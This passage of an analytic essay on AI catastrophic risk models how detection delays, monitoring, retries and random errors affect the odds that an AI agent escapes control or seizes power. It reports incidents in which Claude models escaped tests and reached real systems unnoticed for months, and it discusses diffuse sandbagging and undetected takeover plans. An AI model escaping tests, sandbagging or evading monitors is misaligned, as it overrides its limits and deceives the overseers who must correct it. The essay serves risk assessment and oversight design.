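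A delay matters even if people catch every failure in the end. Suppose an agent makes one attempt a day, each with a 1% chance, and nobody stops it until some time after the first attempt:

| Time before somebody stops the agent | Chance that it has succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% |
| 1 week | 7% |
| 30 days | 26% |
| 81 days | 56% |
| 7 months | 88% |

One of Anthropic's more serious security incidents went unnoticed for roughly seven months. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that this prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three cases of Claude reaching the open internet. But the search missed a set of runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found these runs in August while gathering material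 for METR, and discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into somebody's real systems in January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. When two searches find the same things, there is usually little left to find, provided that they tend to miss different things. Both of these searches relied on AI to read the transcripts, so they may have missed the same cases.

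The cases also differ from a secret plot. Anthropic points out that Claude didn't try to hide what it had done or work with other agents, and an agent that did would probably be harder to catch. But the exercises told Claude to attack computers, so an attack stood out less than it would have from an agent doing the company's accounts.

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the cases people found, because the missed cases aren't counted. The dates do show that even an agent making no effort to hide could go unnoticed for months in 2026. Anthropic has since changed its methods. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. The company also turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such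 behaviour.

### Gradual gains without a fixed plan

An agent doesn't need to win every time if it can afford to lose. Imagine one that starts with 10 units of money and plays repeated rounds, gaining or losing one unit in each. It succeeds if it reaches 100 units and fails if it runs out. The last two columns add a small chance that each loss leads somebody to notice and stop it:

| Chance of winning each round | No detection | 0.1% chance of detection per loss | 1% chance of detection per loss |
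|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 55% | 87% | 59% | 3% |
| 60% | 98% | 82% | 18% |

With a 55% chance of winning each round, the agent reaches 100 units 87% of the time, in a game that lasts about 770 rounds on average. A plan in which 770 steps must all succeed, each with a 55% chance, would almost certainly fail. But even a small chance of detection after each loss greatly lowers the agent's chance of success, because it loses hundreds of rounds. The model also assumes that the agent can't lose more than one unit per round. An agent that could lose everything in one round would do much worse.

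This course resembles diffuse sandbagging, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats separately. In diffuse sandbagging, a model deliberately does slightly worse work than it could on many tasks. No single task would have to go wrong, so there might be no incident to find. If a model's success rate on some kind of research fell from 50% to 45%, a company would need to compare about 1,600 tasks from before the drop with 1,600 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. It would also have to know that the tasks hadn't become harder.

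People could also lose control gradually without any AI trying to take it. A company might let an AI choose its suppliers, then set its prices, then decide whom to hire, until no employee knew how to do those jobs. This reverses the sceptic's argument about reliability, because the company would take these jobs away from an AI that kept making mistakes and give more to one that did them well. According to URIBurner, METR's assessment left out this sort of indirect undermining of human control.

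### A short act with large effects

A three-step plan has about an even chance of success if each step succeeds 79% of the time, and today's agents exceed that rate on many short tasks. The limit on a short plan is access. The bank clerk can wire the reserves abroad only because somebody gave the clerk the authority to move money. Most people lack that authority, so they couldn't do the same however reliable they were.

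So the danger of a short act depends on what people let AIs do and how often. Suppose an AI with enough access to cause a disaster does so in one session in a million. After a million sessions, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. A monitor that blocks 80% of disastrous acts would reduce it to 18%.

A monitor that reviews actions afterwards would not prevent the first disaster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and describes both monitoring after the fact and measures that block an action. Reviewing transcripts the next day may be enough if an agent has to try a hundred times, or if engineers can undo the damage. If the first success does permanent damage, only measures that block the action would help.

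Anthropic's researchers also study small harmful acts for what they suggest about larger ones. In a set of case studies, they looked at agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. None of these acts would be a catastrophe alone, but developers can measure them while the larger threats are still hypothetical.

### Whether unreliable plans buy time

An economic analysis posted on an online forum in early 2026 argues that agents' unreliability on long tasks gives people time for safety work. The analysis, which sets aside misuse by humans, treats a month-long plan as 160 hours of human work. It uses a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.7, within the range Hamilton found for leading models. It starts from a 50% time horizon of five hours in February 2026 and assumes the horizon doubles every seven months.

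METR's later measurements have overtaken these dates. The analysis expected a 40-hour horizon in November 2027, and the leading models reached it about a year earlier. The last column keeps the same curve but starts from 40 hours in November 2026 and uses the newer doubling time of 3.6 months:

| Chance of completing a 160-hour plan | 50% time horizon needed | Date in the forum analysis | Date on the newer trend |
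|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 hours | July 2027 | already passed |
| 25% | 59 hours | March 2028 | January 2027 |
| 50% | 160 hours | January 2029 | June 2027 |

The newer dates could be much too early for a harmful plan. METR's tasks are easier to check than most real work and involve no opponent. Horizons may also start to grow more slowly. But the argument that there is still time was a forecast of how fast AI would progress, and so far progress has been faster than it assumed.

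AI may also speed up the research that improves AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July 2026 models were low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The forum analysis has two other arguments, which don't depend on dates. One is that failure costs money. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would need about six attempts on average to finish a 160-hour job. The analysis puts the cost at about $17,500 for computing and $30,000 for people to check the work, compared with $24,000 to pay a person to do the job. Companies would therefore have good reason to give agents short jobs and check them often, which would leave a disloyal agent little time unwatched. This seems right about companies, but it is less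 convincing about an AI that has escaped supervision, since it wouldn't pay people to check its work, and the computing alone costs less than the human worker.

The other argument is that splitting a long plan among several agents makes it less likely to succeed. With a 40-hour horizon, one agent has a 16% chance of completing 160 hours of work. If ten agents each do a 16-hour piece, each has a 69% chance of finishing, so all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time. The analysis attributes this to the falling hazard rate, since each new agent starts over in the early hours, when failure is most likely.

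That comparison gives each agent one try. If somebody can check each piece and allow up to three independent tries, the chance of completing a piece rises to 97% and the chance of completing the whole plan rises to 75%. The explanation is also shaky, since the hazard may appear to fall only because METR's tasks are a mixture of easy and impossible ones. According to the same analysis, a chain of short jobs with retries would almost certainly finish eventually, and ten attempts at the whole plan would give an 83% chance of success. The analysis is therefore reassuring mostly about plans that allow only one attempt or whose parts are hard to check.

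### Whether random errors make AI safer

*The Hot Mess of AI* gives a different reason for hope: an AI may be too inconsistent to pursue a harmful goal for long. Hägele and colleagues gave models the same science questions and coding tasks at least 30 times each. They then compared runs in which a model reasoned or acted for longer than usual with its shorter runs on the same task. The longer runs did about as well, but more of their error was random. This is better evidence than comparing long tasks with short ones, because the task's difficulty stays the same.

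Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As the models got bigger, they improved more quickly at identifying that point than at moving towards it steadily. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The main difficulty with applying this to future models is that a plan that is hard for one model may be easy for its successor. This matters because larger models became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent only on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are already far weaker than the best ones now.

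The study also measures errors against a known right answer, in tasks where the researchers think training rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, most errors could become consistent ones as models improve. For example, a company that rewarded an AI for writing pleasing reports might get one that reliably misled people.

An AI's behaviour can vary randomly between runs even if it pursues a goal within each one. For example, an AI that picked a different harmful goal each time and worked steadily towards it would score as inconsistent on the study's measure.

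Random errors hurt a long serial plan but make repeated attempts more useful. If a hundred copies fail at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is closer to the 63% figure than to the 1%. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question shrinks random error in proportion to the number of answers but does not reduce consistent error. They add that this is usually impractical for actions in the world, which an agent often can't undo and retry. So random errors are more reassuring about plans with one irreversible chance than about work that an agent can repeat unseen.

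### Harm from plans that miss their aim

The analysis so far has counted a plan as a success only if it reaches its goal, but a plan can fail and still do harm. Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union failed to achieve its goal but killed millions of people.

Suppose an AI's attempt to seize power has a 5% chance of working, and one in five failures causes mass deaths. The chance of mass deaths from a failed attempt is then 19%, nearly four times the chance that the AI succeeds, so an estimate of its chance of success would leave out most of the danger. The one-in-five figure is only illustrative, and the real share would depend a lot on the plan. An AI that failed while trying to earn money would probably hurt nobody, but one that failed halfway through an attack on a country's power supply might leave hospitals without electricity.

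If AIs run factories and power grids, the random errors that would spoil a takeover could cause disasters even if the AIs had no hostile goal, as Hägele and colleagues' comparison with industrial accidents implies. People would therefore want these AIs to be reliable, but the same reliability would make an AI dangerous if it had the wrong goal.

Some failures would make people safer, because a clumsy attempt that did little damage could lead a government to shut down similar systems or a developer to fix its training. But somebody would have to recognise the attempt, and the Japanese authorities failed to recognise Aum Shinrikyo's early biological attacks.
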